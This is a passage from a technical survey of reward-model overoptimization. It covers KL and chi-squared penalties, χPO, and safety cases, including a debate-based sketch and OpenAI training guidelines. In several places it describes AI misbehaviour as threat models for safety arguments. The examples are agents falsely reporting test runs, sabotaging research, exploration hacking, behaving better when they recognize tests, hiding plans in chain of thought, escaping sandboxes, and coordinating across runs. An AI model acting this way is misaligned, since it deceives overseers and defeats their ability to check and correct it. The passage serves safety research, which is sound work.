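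Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose $r$ when the true reward is unknown. They tried several values in each test environment and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin dosing, and the value for a language model was 0.4.

Another version is for developers who know which features matter but not how much each one matters. It assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of those features, which rules out many contrived cases and shows under which weights the policy would perform worst. Its advantage shrank when the true reward included features missing from training.

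### Results in simulators

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties on five tasks where optimizing a proxy goes wrong. For each task, they trained policies with several penalty weights and five random seeds per weight. The table shows the median true reward at the best weight. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | $\chi^2$ penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
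|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy ended up much worse than the reference policy. The glucose task shows why it can matter whether the penalty applies to actions or to occupancy. The proxy in that task counts the cost of insulin, so the policy learns to give slightly less of it. Each dose is close to the reference policy's, so a penalty on actions barely increases, even though the simulated patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on occupancy does increase, because the reference policy rarely reaches those glucose levels.

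For a chatbot that gives one answer per prompt, the two kinds of penalty are the same. The table shows only a small advantage of 0.13 for $\chi^2$ over KL in that task, while results with the KL penalty had a standard deviation of 0.27 across seeds. The "true reward" was a larger reward model, which may share some of the smaller one's errors.

These results are somewhat optimistic because Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to pick the best penalty weight, which Liu and colleagues point out nobody could do in practice. Liu and colleagues also found that the original method estimated occupancy poorly. The method estimates the ratios from the output of a second network trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. When this network was trained too little, the policies still reached states the reference policy had never visited, where the theorem doesn't apply. More training reduced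 this, and policies trained against the adversary had better worst-case returns than the original method's. The estimation problem largely disappears for a single answer from a language model, because the model itself gives the probability of every answer it produces.

### Why a KL penalty can be too weak

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while $\chi^2$ averages the ratio itself. Logarithms grow slowly, so a KL limit leaves room for a few answers to become enormously more likely. To compare the measures, set each limit just high enough to allow the top-half selection in the example above. An answer that starts at one in a million can then become as common as this:

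| What the developer limits | Limit | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|---|
| Largest probability ratio | 2 | 2 in a million |
| $\chi^2$ divergence | 1 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| KL divergence | 0.69 | about 7 in 100 |

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that for some reward models a KL limit gives no protection against wasted optimization. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.) They write the score as true reward plus error. The error is heavy-tailed if, among the reference policy's answers, the frequency of large errors falls more slowly than any exponential as the errors get larger.

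Suppose errors above $t$ occur with probability $1/t^3$, so errors above 1,000 have a probability of one in a billion. If the policy gives answers with such errors 1% of the time, its average score rises by at least 10, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. If it instead gives answers with errors above a million once in 100,000 times, the average also rises by at least 10, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003. The general theorem is that with heavy tails a policy can reach any average score at any KL divergence above zero. If errors instead follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 10 requires a KL divergence of at least 50.

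If true reward has light tails, a policy that stays very close to the reference policy has nearly the same true reward. "Catastrophic" therefore means here that the score rises greatly while true reward barely changes. But harm can also have heavy tails, as financial losses do, and then, by the same mathematics, a policy with a tiny KL divergence from the reference policy can have an arbitrarily large expected loss.

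Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in two public reward models. Scores for 16,000 answers written by a Llama chat model followed a roughly normal curve. They also searched one reward model for token strings with extreme scores. The highest-scoring string they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. It was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by only about 0.02. A stronger search might find strings with more extreme scores, since there are more than $10^{2000}$ possible strings.

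Light-tailed errors are not enough for safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that optimization with a weak enough KL penalty raises true reward without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward. Optimizing against real reward models still leads to overoptimization, which they attribute to dependence between the errors and true reward. Undeserved high scores often come from something people dislike, such as padding. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

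Bounding the scores prevents the heavy-tailed failure, but training can still increase an answer's probability by an exponentially large factor. If scores lie between 0 and 5 and the penalty weight $\beta$ is 0.1, the policy that maximizes the KL-penalized score can make an answer up to $e^{50}$, or about $5\times10^{21}$, times as likely as it was under the reference policy. Increases of this size explain Fluri and colleagues' finding that KL-regularized training can still be unsafe.

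### Pessimism through a chi-squared penalty

The pessimistic method of Zhu and colleagues avoids such failures, but it calculates its allowance for uncertainty from fixed linear features, and deep networks have no comparable formula. One substitute is to train several reward models and combine their scores cautiously. When Liu and colleagues tested such an ensemble against their own method, the ensemble improved only a little on the reference policy's true reward and had the lower worst-case return. Reward models trained on the same comparisons can make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that a score is right.

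A $\chi^2$ penalty makes the policy cautious without estimating uncertainty answer by answer. Let $e$ be the reward model's error on an answer. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e|\;\le\;\sqrt{1+\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^2]}$$

If the typical (root-mean-square) error on the reference policy's answers is 0.1, the average error on the new policy's answers is at most 0.14 when $\chi^2$ is 1, and at most 1.0 when $\chi^2$ is 99. The corresponding inequality for KL holds only when errors have light tails.

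Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, turn this into a training method called $\chi^2$-preference optimization, or χPO. It modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats $\beta$ times the logarithm of an answer's probability ratio as its reward, and adjusts the policy until these implied rewards fit the recorded choices. In χPO the implied reward is

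$$\beta\left(\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}+\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right)$$

The extra term corresponds to adding a $\chi^2$ penalty to the KL penalty. (Huang and colleagues define $\chi^2$ with an additional factor of ½.) Large ratios now grow linearly with the reward instead of exponentially. With scores between 0 and 5 and $\beta=0.1$, the policy that maximizes the penalized score makes no answer more than 51 times as likely as before.

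An example from Huang and colleagues shows the difference. An ordinary answer, A, makes up half of the reference policy's output and is worth 0.5. Answers B and C each have a probability of one in 2,000. One of them is worth 1, while the other and every remaining answer are worth 0. The developer has 1,000 comparisons of answers drawn from the reference policy. About 14% of the time, neither B nor C appears in any comparison, so the data can't show which is better, and the reward model may score the worse one higher.

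With $\beta=0.03$, the KL-penalized policy gives the worthless answer more than 99.9% of the time. The policy with the added $\chi^2$ penalty gives it less than 1% of the time and nearly always gives A. Both use the same mistaken reward model. A larger $\beta$ would keep the KL-penalized policy closer to the reference policy, but it would also keep giving worthless answers that the reference policy gives often. In a more elaborate example, Huang and colleagues prove that DPO fails for every $\beta$.

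### A vacuous bound on a useful mechanism

Theorem 3.1 of Huang and colleagues compares the trained policy $\hat\pi$ with any other policy $\pi^*$. With a suitable $\beta$ and probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;V_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

The symbol $\lesssim$ hides a constant. True rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, gaps between implied rewards are at most $V_{\max}$, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the network could represent. $C^{\pi^*}$ is the coverage coefficient of the comparison policy alone, whereas DPO's guarantee depends on the worst coverage of any policy in the class. This is an advance in the theory because χPO can perform nearly as well as any policy the data cover well, even if they cover other policies badly.

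Suppose $R_{\max}$ and $V_{\max}$ are 5 and the hidden constant and coverage coefficient are 1. For a network with seven billion 16-bit parameters, $\log|\Pi|$ is about 78 billion. With a million comparisons, the square root is 279. Multiplying it by 5 and by $e^{10}$ gives a bound of about thirty million, while the largest possible regret is 5.

The theorem also assumes the Bradley–Terry model and a form of realizability, meaning that some setting of the network's weights gives exactly the policy that is optimal under the combined penalty. Huang and colleagues prove that a guarantee of this kind needs some restriction on preferences, such as the Bradley–Terry model. If preferences can take any form, including cycles, and the data cover only one good policy, then any method's expected shortfall stays above a fixed level in at least one of two possible cases, even with unlimited recorded comparisons.

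The limit of 51 on the probability ratio still holds, because it follows from the range of the scores and the shape of the penalty. By the inequality at the start of this section, a harm rate of one in a million would become at most 51 in a million, even if the scores were worthless. But the limit applies to the policy that maximizes the penalized score, and training only approximates that policy. A network fitted to a finite set of comparisons could exceed the limit on answers far from the data. Best-of-$n$ avoids this problem because it returns only answers that the reference policy produced.

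Huang and colleagues tested χPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using a language model with about a billion parameters. GPT-4o judged how often each policy's summaries beat a fixed baseline. The figures are averages over three runs.

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
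| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting for DPO, in the top row, the difference is well within the margin of error. χPO's advantage is that it still works when the developer trains too long or sets $\beta$ too low. Part of that advantage comes from the comparison itself, because at the same $\beta$ χPO has DPO's penalty plus another, and its policies did stay closer to the reference policy. Comparing the two methods at equal KL divergence would better show whether the $\chi^2$ term limits the right changes or simply limits change more. Still, a developer without a reliable measure of true reward can't tune $\beta$ carefully, so they would value a method that tolerates a bad choice.

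### What the limits cost

A ratio cap limits the probability of good answers as much as that of bad ones. If the reference policy solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, best-of-16 solves it at most 1.6% of the time, even with a perfect reward model. Penalties can be just as restrictive. In the pandemic simulation, the best policy that Laidlaw and colleagues trained with any penalty achieved only about a fifth of the improvement that training on the true reward did. A low cap is a serious drawback for a developer who wants to use feedback to teach a model a new capability, rather than to make it use an existing one more reliably.

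The reference policy must also cause harm so rarely that a multiple of its rate would still be acceptable. Suppose it flatters users in 5% of its answers, and the reward model scores those answers highest. A quantilizer that picks from the top sixteenth would flatter 80% of the time, and best-of-16 would 56% of the time. The cap holds in both cases but offers little protection. Relatedly, MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions often have very high or very low expected utility. The approach is better suited to harms that the reference policy almost never causes than to common faults like flattery.

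To keep the harm rate below one in 100,000 with a cap of 16, the developer needs a reference policy that causes harm less than once in 1.6 million answers. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 4.8 million independent trials without a failure, whereas testing the final policy directly would take about 300,000. But the developer can test the reference policy before training, and the result covers every later policy that respects the cap. The result still applies only to the prompts the developer tested. If users find a prompt to which the reference policy responds harmfully half the time, a cap of 16 permits a harmful response every time.

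Harm can also build up over a series of decisions. For example, a trading agent's reference policy might sell heavily on 1% of days, independently each day, in a market that crashes only if the agent sells heavily five days running. The chance of a crash over any given five days would be one in ten billion. A cap of 16 on each day's decision would let the agent sell heavily on 16% of days, which would raise that chance to about one in 10,000, a million times higher. This is one reason quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, as Taylor showed.

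A developer can avoid the compounding by capping the ratio for the whole five days, for example by simulating 16 complete runs and carrying out the one with the highest score. This requires a simulator good enough to stand in for the market, because an agent trading in the real market can't try 16 weeks and keep only the best one.

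## The case for a structured safety argument

The proven cap on the trading agent gives no protection if the simulator behaves unlike the real market, and no theorem can show that the two match. Similarly, anyone relying on tests has to show that the tested prompts resemble the ones users will send. Advocates of safety cases think a theorem or test can settle a decision only after the developer has explained in writing why it applies to the deployed system and other people have checked the reasoning.

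A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AI researchers borrowed the idea from safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Those industries include aviation and nuclear power.

### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A safety case starts with a top claim about a particular system, use and harm. For example, a developer might claim that a coding agent, when the company's own engineers use it, falsely reports having run its tests in at most one task in 1,000. Nobody can check this directly before the engineers have used the agent, so the developer splits it into sub-claims that are easier to check:

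- On tasks like those in the test set, the agent makes a false report at most once in 1,000 tasks.
- The engineers will give the agent tasks like those in the test set.
- The agent behaves the same way in real use as it does in tests.

Evidence is whatever supports a claim directly. A run of 3,000 test tasks without a false report would support the first claim. For the second, the developer could compare the test tasks with a sample of the engineers' past requests. The evidence depends on assumptions, for example that nobody, including the agent, can alter the logs that show which tests ran. If an assumption matters, the developer should turn it into a claim with its own evidence.

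A defeater is a possible fact that would make a claim false or its evidence insufficient. The third claim would fail if the agent could recognize tests and behaved better in them. The developer has to show that this isn't happening, perhaps by auditing logs from real work, or explain why it wouldn't matter.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses a notation called "claims, arguments, evidence", in which every step from one claim to another needs a stated reason. If the sub-claims don't logically imply the claim above them, the developer adds a side-claim explaining why they are enough. For example, if the developer replaced "the agent does not deceive engineers" with the claim about test reports, the side-claim would have to explain why other deceptions, such as hiding a bug the agent couldn't fix, are rare or harmless.

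### A theorem as a piece of evidence

In a safety case, the linear theorem of Zhu and colleagues would be evidence for a claim such as "the policy's regret is at most 0.1". If the proof is correct, the theorem doesn't need testing, but it applies only if its assumptions hold. Each assumption therefore becomes a claim that the developer has to support.

| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The true reward is a weighted sum of the fixed features | The fitted reward's errors on new comparisons show no pattern, such as more errors on long answers |
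| People choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts | Repeated judgments of the same answers show no cycles, and reward gaps add up |
| The comparisons cover the directions that matter | A coverage coefficient measured for a named comparison policy |
| Training found the pessimistic policy that the theorem describes | The same training code finds the right policy on problems with known solutions |
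| Users' prompts resemble the prompts in the theorem | A comparison of logged prompts with training prompts |

All the evidence in the table comes from measurement, so a developer who relies on a theorem still has to test, although the theorem changes what they test. Measurements can refute these claims more easily than establish them. For example, finding no cycle in 2,000 comparisons doesn't show that the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. If any of the claims is false, the theorem doesn't support its conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true.

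To get from low regret to safety, the developer also needs to claim that the annotators' judgments favor safe behavior, which no version of the theorem could establish. If annotators consistently prefer flattery, a flattering policy can have zero regret by their judgments.

### An argument built around debate

Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote what they describe as the first safety case sketch to use theory about training, instead of test results, as its central evidence. A sketch leaves many details hypothetical but shows what a developer would have to establish. AISI had explained in 2024 that tests of capabilities were enough while models could not cause the most severe harms, but that much more capable models might need other kinds of evidence.

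In the sketch, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman agent to do AI research, and the danger is that the agent sabotages the work, for example by faking results. People can't efficiently judge this research, so their direct comparisons would be poor feedback. Debate is meant to provide better feedback. One copy of the model, the prover, supports an answer by breaking it into subclaims, and another copy, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability. They follow a single line of disagreement until they reach a subclaim simple enough for a person, or a model imitating a person, to judge. The verdict determines the debaters' rewards.

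The developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to optimal play, so that neither could gain much by changing its policy.
2. Debaters that play this well are wrong in at most a share $\varepsilon'$ of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, $\varepsilon$.
4. An agent with an error rate of $\varepsilon$ cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

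Theorists have to prove two things. The first is that near-optimal debaters can exist with realistic computing power, and in particular that the estimator needs only polynomially more computation than the prover. The second is that such debaters give nearly the same answers as an exhaustive debate, which follows every possible argument and counterargument to its end and has a judge rule on each. An exhaustive debate would be too long to run, but Buhl and colleagues expect its answers would mostly be true. They compare a single debate to a game of Go, which follows only one path through the possible moves but is still evidence of which player is stronger.

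The main obstacle to the second proof is the obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can find in a feasible amount of time. A single debate might therefore miss the flaw, though an exhaustive one would expose it. Buhl and colleagues are optimistic that their protocol makes such arguments a losing strategy, provided that small changes in the probabilities don't change the final answer. They call this condition stability and leave the box for its evidence blank. If the condition fails, the protocol returns no answer, which makes the agent less useful without making it more dangerous.

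Even with both proofs, the developer would have to show that training actually produced near-optimal debaters. If further training brings little improvement, that is some evidence. But a debater might avoid trying a good strategy so that training can't reinforce it, for instance by never using a counterargument that it is concealing from people. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to rule out this behavior, called exploration hacking. One of their ideas is to freeze the prover and keep training the estimator against it. If the prover's reward doesn't fall much, the prover was probably not avoiding good strategies.

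Experiments also have to show that the judges are good enough. Random errors should average out over training, but a bias toward certain false arguments would not. The developer could hold trial debates about mathematical questions with known answers, but judges who do well on these may do worse on questions whose answers nobody can check. By 2025, experiments had found that debate makes judges more accurate when the debaters have information the judge lacks, but had not found this benefit when the debaters have little or no extra information.

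### How many errors the deployment can tolerate

The fourth claim depends on where the agent works. Buhl and colleagues describe an agent that works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and does work that would take a human one to two weeks. The agent sends back a research paper, and the developer then resets the data centre. Another version of the model debates the paper several times, and the developer uses it only if it passes every time.

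These precautions are supposed to make the setting "low-stakes", meaning that a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. Let $\rho$ be the most damage a single decision can do, $k$ the number of decisions before the model is next retrained, and $T$ the total number of decisions. Compared with an aligned system, the total loss is then at most of order

$$\rho k\sqrt{T}+\rho\,\varepsilon' T$$

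Suppose one decision can do at most $1,000 of damage, retraining happens every 10 decisions, and $\varepsilon'$ is 0.1%. Over a million decisions, ignoring constants, the first term is $10 million and the second is $1 million. At that point, the developer would reduce the total more by retraining twice as often than by halving the error rate of the debates. As decisions accumulate, the first term shrinks per decision, while the second stays at $1 per decision.

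Buhl and colleagues also reason about individual attacks. Suppose sabotaging a paper takes at least 10 bad actions, and the agent takes 1,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.1%. It then makes one error per run on average. If errors were independent, about one run in 10 million would contain 10 or more.

But Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much damage as possible, as if a skilled adversary had chosen it, and such an adversary would not spread its errors evenly. An agent could behave perfectly in nine runs out of ten, take 10 bad actions in the tenth, and still have an error rate of 0.1%. The limit on the average error rate therefore guarantees only that sabotage is possible in at most one run in ten.

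Limiting each run to a few errors would also not help if the agent could spread an attack over several runs. Resetting the data centre should prevent this, but Buhl and colleagues note that the agent might interfere with the reset. Different runs might also coordinate without communicating, because the same model controls them all. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the overall argument is "not strong with current techniques".

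### What OpenAI would require before training continues

OpenAI proposed a more immediate use for such arguments in September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped their restrictions. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" because it expects that making arguments about AI as rigorous as those about aircraft or nuclear plants will be difficult.

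Some of the guidelines reported in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* concern the reward itself. Both people and AI agents should check the training data, and graders should penalize models that exploit flaws in a task. Developers should also track how often models recognize that they are being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress. Automated graders should not have access to a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, because the model could learn to write reasoning that scores well and hides its plans from monitors.

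Other guidelines cover the possibility that training produces a misaligned model anyway. Developers should use versions of the model saved during the run to attack the sandboxes, the isolated environments in which it trains. They should also keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions and run a live monitor that can alert a person and pause the run before any harm occurs.

The proposal also assigns responsibility for the decision. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*), several senior managers should review the safety case, and each should be able to veto the run. The managers in charge of the training should answer for the safety case and for any incidents, including in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically. Developers should also be able to trace where a misaligned model's outputs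 went, such as into another model's training data.

None of these requirements needs a theorem about reward learning, but they don't yet form an argument. Unalterable records, for example, support the claim that investigators could find out what an agent did, but the developer would still have to explain why the precautions together make the run safe enough. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was unsure that the proposal would be enough, but thought that fully implementing it would put the company far ahead of current practice.

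The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. By November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process already in use. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. During research, when there is less evidence about a model's alignment, the company relies more on sandboxes and monitoring. The safety argument therefore rests on different claims at each stage, and a case that justified training wouldn't automatically justify release.

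### Who checks the argument

People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, especially if their employer wants to release it. A safety case can make this confirmation bias harder to notice, because a long, orderly document looks thorough even if its authors never searched hard for problems. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins and colleagues object that work on alignment safety cases has tended to use them to justify systems after development, whereas established practice is to use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. OpenAI partly meets this objection by proposing that developers make the argument before training continues, when they can still change the system easily.

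Looking for defeaters is another partial remedy. The developer can ask someone other than the authors to find them, and can refuse to accept a claim until its authors have answered each one. Authors can also do some of this themselves, as Buhl and colleagues do in their sketch, which includes blank evidence boxes and many possible reasons why it might fail. But a list of defeaters contains only what somebody has thought of, so the sketch also includes a claim that there are no further problems with the exhaustive debate. The only evidence for that claim would be that enough people had tried to find some.

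Outside reviewers have less to gain from a favorable answer, but they depend on the developer for access. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their work is meant to complement OpenAI's safety cases. Apollo will examine four claims that could appear in a safety case: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that demanding tests don't elicit subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

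Apollo will publish its conclusions, along with any questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

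A company's internal review depends on whether staff feel free to object. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety case program. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak, and that the company needs outside experts and clear procedures. They say they acted within the working norms of the time. OpenAI replied that they had violated policies on sensitive information and that the decision was unrelated to raising safety concerns, as quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

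Governments were not filling the gap in October 2026. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that capabilities have outpaced several practices for managing risk, but AISI does not seek to impose requirements on developers. The practices that US agencies published that month are also voluntary, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. They include working with external auditors and continuing a training run only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk.

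### How confidence shrinks

Suppose a safety case depends on five independent claims, and the developer is 95% confident in each. The chance that all five are true is $0.95^5$, or about 77%. With 20 such claims, it is about 36%. To be 95% confident in the whole argument, the developer would need about 99% confidence in each of the five claims, or 99.7% in each of the 20.

The same arithmetic applies to a theorem that holds "with probability 95%". If it has four independent assumptions and each is 90% likely to be true, the chance that all four are true and the guarantee holds is only about 62%.

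A developer who releases a system without a safety case because it "tested well" has the same problem, since they rely on many of the same claims without having counted them. The 77% is the chance that every step of the argument holds, but the system might be safe even if a step fails. If it would be safe in nine out of ten such cases, the overall chance that it is safe would be about 98%. That nine out of ten is a guess about a situation the argument doesn't cover, so a cautious developer would give it little weight.

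Confidence can also grow when several arguments support the same conclusion. If two independent arguments each have a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 4%. For this reason, Buhl and colleagues hope to combine debate with tests of behaviour and studies of models' internal workings. True independence is hard to achieve, though. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model can recognize tests, which would make both arguments wrong. If each argument still has a 20% chance of being wrong overall, and their other flaws are independent, the chance that both are wrong is about 11%.

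Most of these percentages have no obvious source, because nobody can repeat a safety case a hundred times and count how often a claim turns out to be true. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025) applied Assurance 2.0, an existing method for building and assessing safety cases, to an argument that a model lacks the ability to help seriously with cyberattacks. They found it "challenging" to put numbers on confidence, but also found that making such estimates can improve the safety case.

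To make the estimates easier to reproduce, Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see one another's responses and then revise their own. They replaced the experts with language models and applied the method to the claims at the bottom of the argument. Anyone can then rerun and inspect the exercise. The estimates may still be inaccurate, since models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes.

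Barrett and colleagues also propose ways to decide which defeaters to investigate first and how to report confidence to the executives who make the decision. An executive would need more than a single percentage, because an overall confidence of 77% could mean that five claims are each slightly doubtful, or that four are certain and all the doubt comes from the fifth. In the second case, the obvious next step is to investigate the doubtful claim, but in the first, no single investigation would help much.

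*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* collects expert views, including a forecast that comprehensive safety cases for catastrophic risks are unlikely for at least four years. The main obstacles are a lack of agreement on methods, gaps in basic science and unsolved technical safety problems. Some of the experts would prioritize transparency instead.

### Whether the argument still needs bounds

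A safety case doesn't replace a bound, because without the bound, something else has to support the same claim. A test can often do this with less effort, but the debate sketch concerns an agent whose work people can't reliably judge. Buhl and colleagues turn to theory because the usual tests are unavailable, since people can't measure the agent's error rate just by reading a sample of its papers.

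A safety case will be less certain than any proof inside it. Anthropic, which has published sketches of safety cases, thinks it is probably infeasible to guarantee an AI system's real-world safety mathematically. It would still like a safety case to support a bound on the probability of catastrophe, if possible. Such a bound would depend partly on tests and expert judgment. AISI likewise expects that, however formal the structure, most of the crucial details will depend on scientific debate about experiments.

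The argument adds a maximum acceptable error rate to the theory. In the example with 1,000 actions per run and sabotage that takes 10 bad actions, suppose the developer wants sabotage to be possible in at most one run in 1,000. Since an agent could concentrate its errors in a few runs, the error rate has to be at most 0.001%. A theorem that guaranteed an error rate of 0.1% would be far from vacuous, but still 100 times too weak.

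## How much harm false assumptions do

A developer who uses a reward-learning theorem in a safety case has to claim that people choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, which is never exactly true. Critics and defenders of the theory disagree about how much this matters. The bounds are still rough guides if a slightly false assumption raises regret only slightly, but the developer can't rely on them at all if it can raise regret to its maximum. Either can happen, depending on what the developer uses the fitted reward for.

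### How people and AI judges depart from the model

People's choices can change when the same options are worded differently. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people and asked students to choose between two programs. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Of 152 students, 72% chose the certain option. When another 155 students read about the same programs in terms of deaths, only 22% chose it. Under a Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap between the certain option and the risky one would be 0.9 with the first wording and −1.3 with the second.

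Some people's choices also form cycles. In 1969, Tversky offered five gambles, each with slightly better odds and a slightly smaller prize than the one before. Some people took the larger prize when comparing neighbors on the list, but took the better odds when comparing the first gamble with the last. Tversky studied eight students chosen from 18 for this tendency, so his results show that such cycles exist but not how common they are. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued in 2011 that most data of this kind fit people whose preferences contain no cycles at any given moment but change over time.

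AI judges can be inconsistent too. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had language models compare pairs of similar answers to questions from MT-Bench, their 80-question test for chatbots, and then compare each pair again in the opposite order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, and Claude-v1 in 24%. Those models are old and near-ties are hard to judge, but under the Bradley–Terry model the order should make no difference.

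Disagreement between annotators is harder to interpret. OpenAI reported that the annotators who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. This is compatible with the Bradley–Terry model, because if everyone shared one reward and picked the better answer 84% of the time, two annotators would agree in $0.84^2+0.16^2$, or 73%, of cases. It is equally compatible with annotators who each judge consistently but have different preferences. The developer could tell these two explanations apart by having the same people judge the same pairs again.

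Choices pooled from annotators with different values violate the Bradley–Terry model even if each annotator follows it exactly. Suppose half the annotators assign A a reward 4 higher than B, and B a reward 4 higher than C, while the other half are indifferent among all three. Together they choose A over B 74% of the time, and B over C equally often. The model then predicts that they choose A over C 89% of the time, but the actual figure is 75% because the indifferent half still splits evenly.

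### When the reward has the wrong shape

Even if people choose exactly as the choice model predicts, the reward model may be unable to represent what they want. For example, suppose answers of one, two and three paragraphs have true rewards of 0, 1 and 0.4, but the reward model can only assign rewards proportional to length. If all three comparisons are equally common, the best-fitting reward rises by about 0.19 per paragraph. A policy that maximizes this reward always writes three paragraphs, which gives 0.6 less true reward than writing two, and collecting more comparisons doesn't reduce this loss.

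The result also depends on which comparisons the developer collects. If the data contain more than about three times as many comparisons between two- and three-paragraph answers as between each of the other pairs, the fitted slope turns negative. The policy then writes one paragraph and loses 1.0. Pessimism doesn't help for long, because the allowance it subtracts shrinks as data accumulate.

How much this error can cost depends on how far the policy moves. Let $\hat R$ be the fitted reward after unlimited data $D$, and suppose that no policy under consideration makes any answer more than $k$ times as common as it was in the data. If $\hat\pi$ maximizes $\hat R$ among those policies and $\pi^*$ is the best of them, then

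$$\text{regret}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}|\hat R-R|+\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}|\hat R-R|\;\le\;2k\,\mathbb{E}_{D}|\hat R-R|$$

With an average error of 0.02 and a cap of 16, regret is at most 0.64. A slightly wrong reward therefore adds only slightly more regret, though the increase can be up to 32 times the average error. Without a cap, there is no such limit.

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compares RLHF and DPO for linear rewards. When the true reward is not linear, the paper's bound for RLHF contains a constant that more data can't remove, while DPO's regret can still shrink if the developer adjusts the penalty weight. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) finds that which method does better depends on whether the class of rewards or the class of policies fails to include the right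 one.

### When misreading a choice is cheap

Small violations of the Bradley–Terry model do little harm when a developer chooses directly between two answers. Suppose actual win rates are always within five percentage points of what the model predicts from the true reward. A developer who knows the actual win rate and picks the more popular answer can be wrong only if the better answer's predicted win rate is below 55%, which means the two answers' true rewards differ by less than ln(55/45), or about 0.2.

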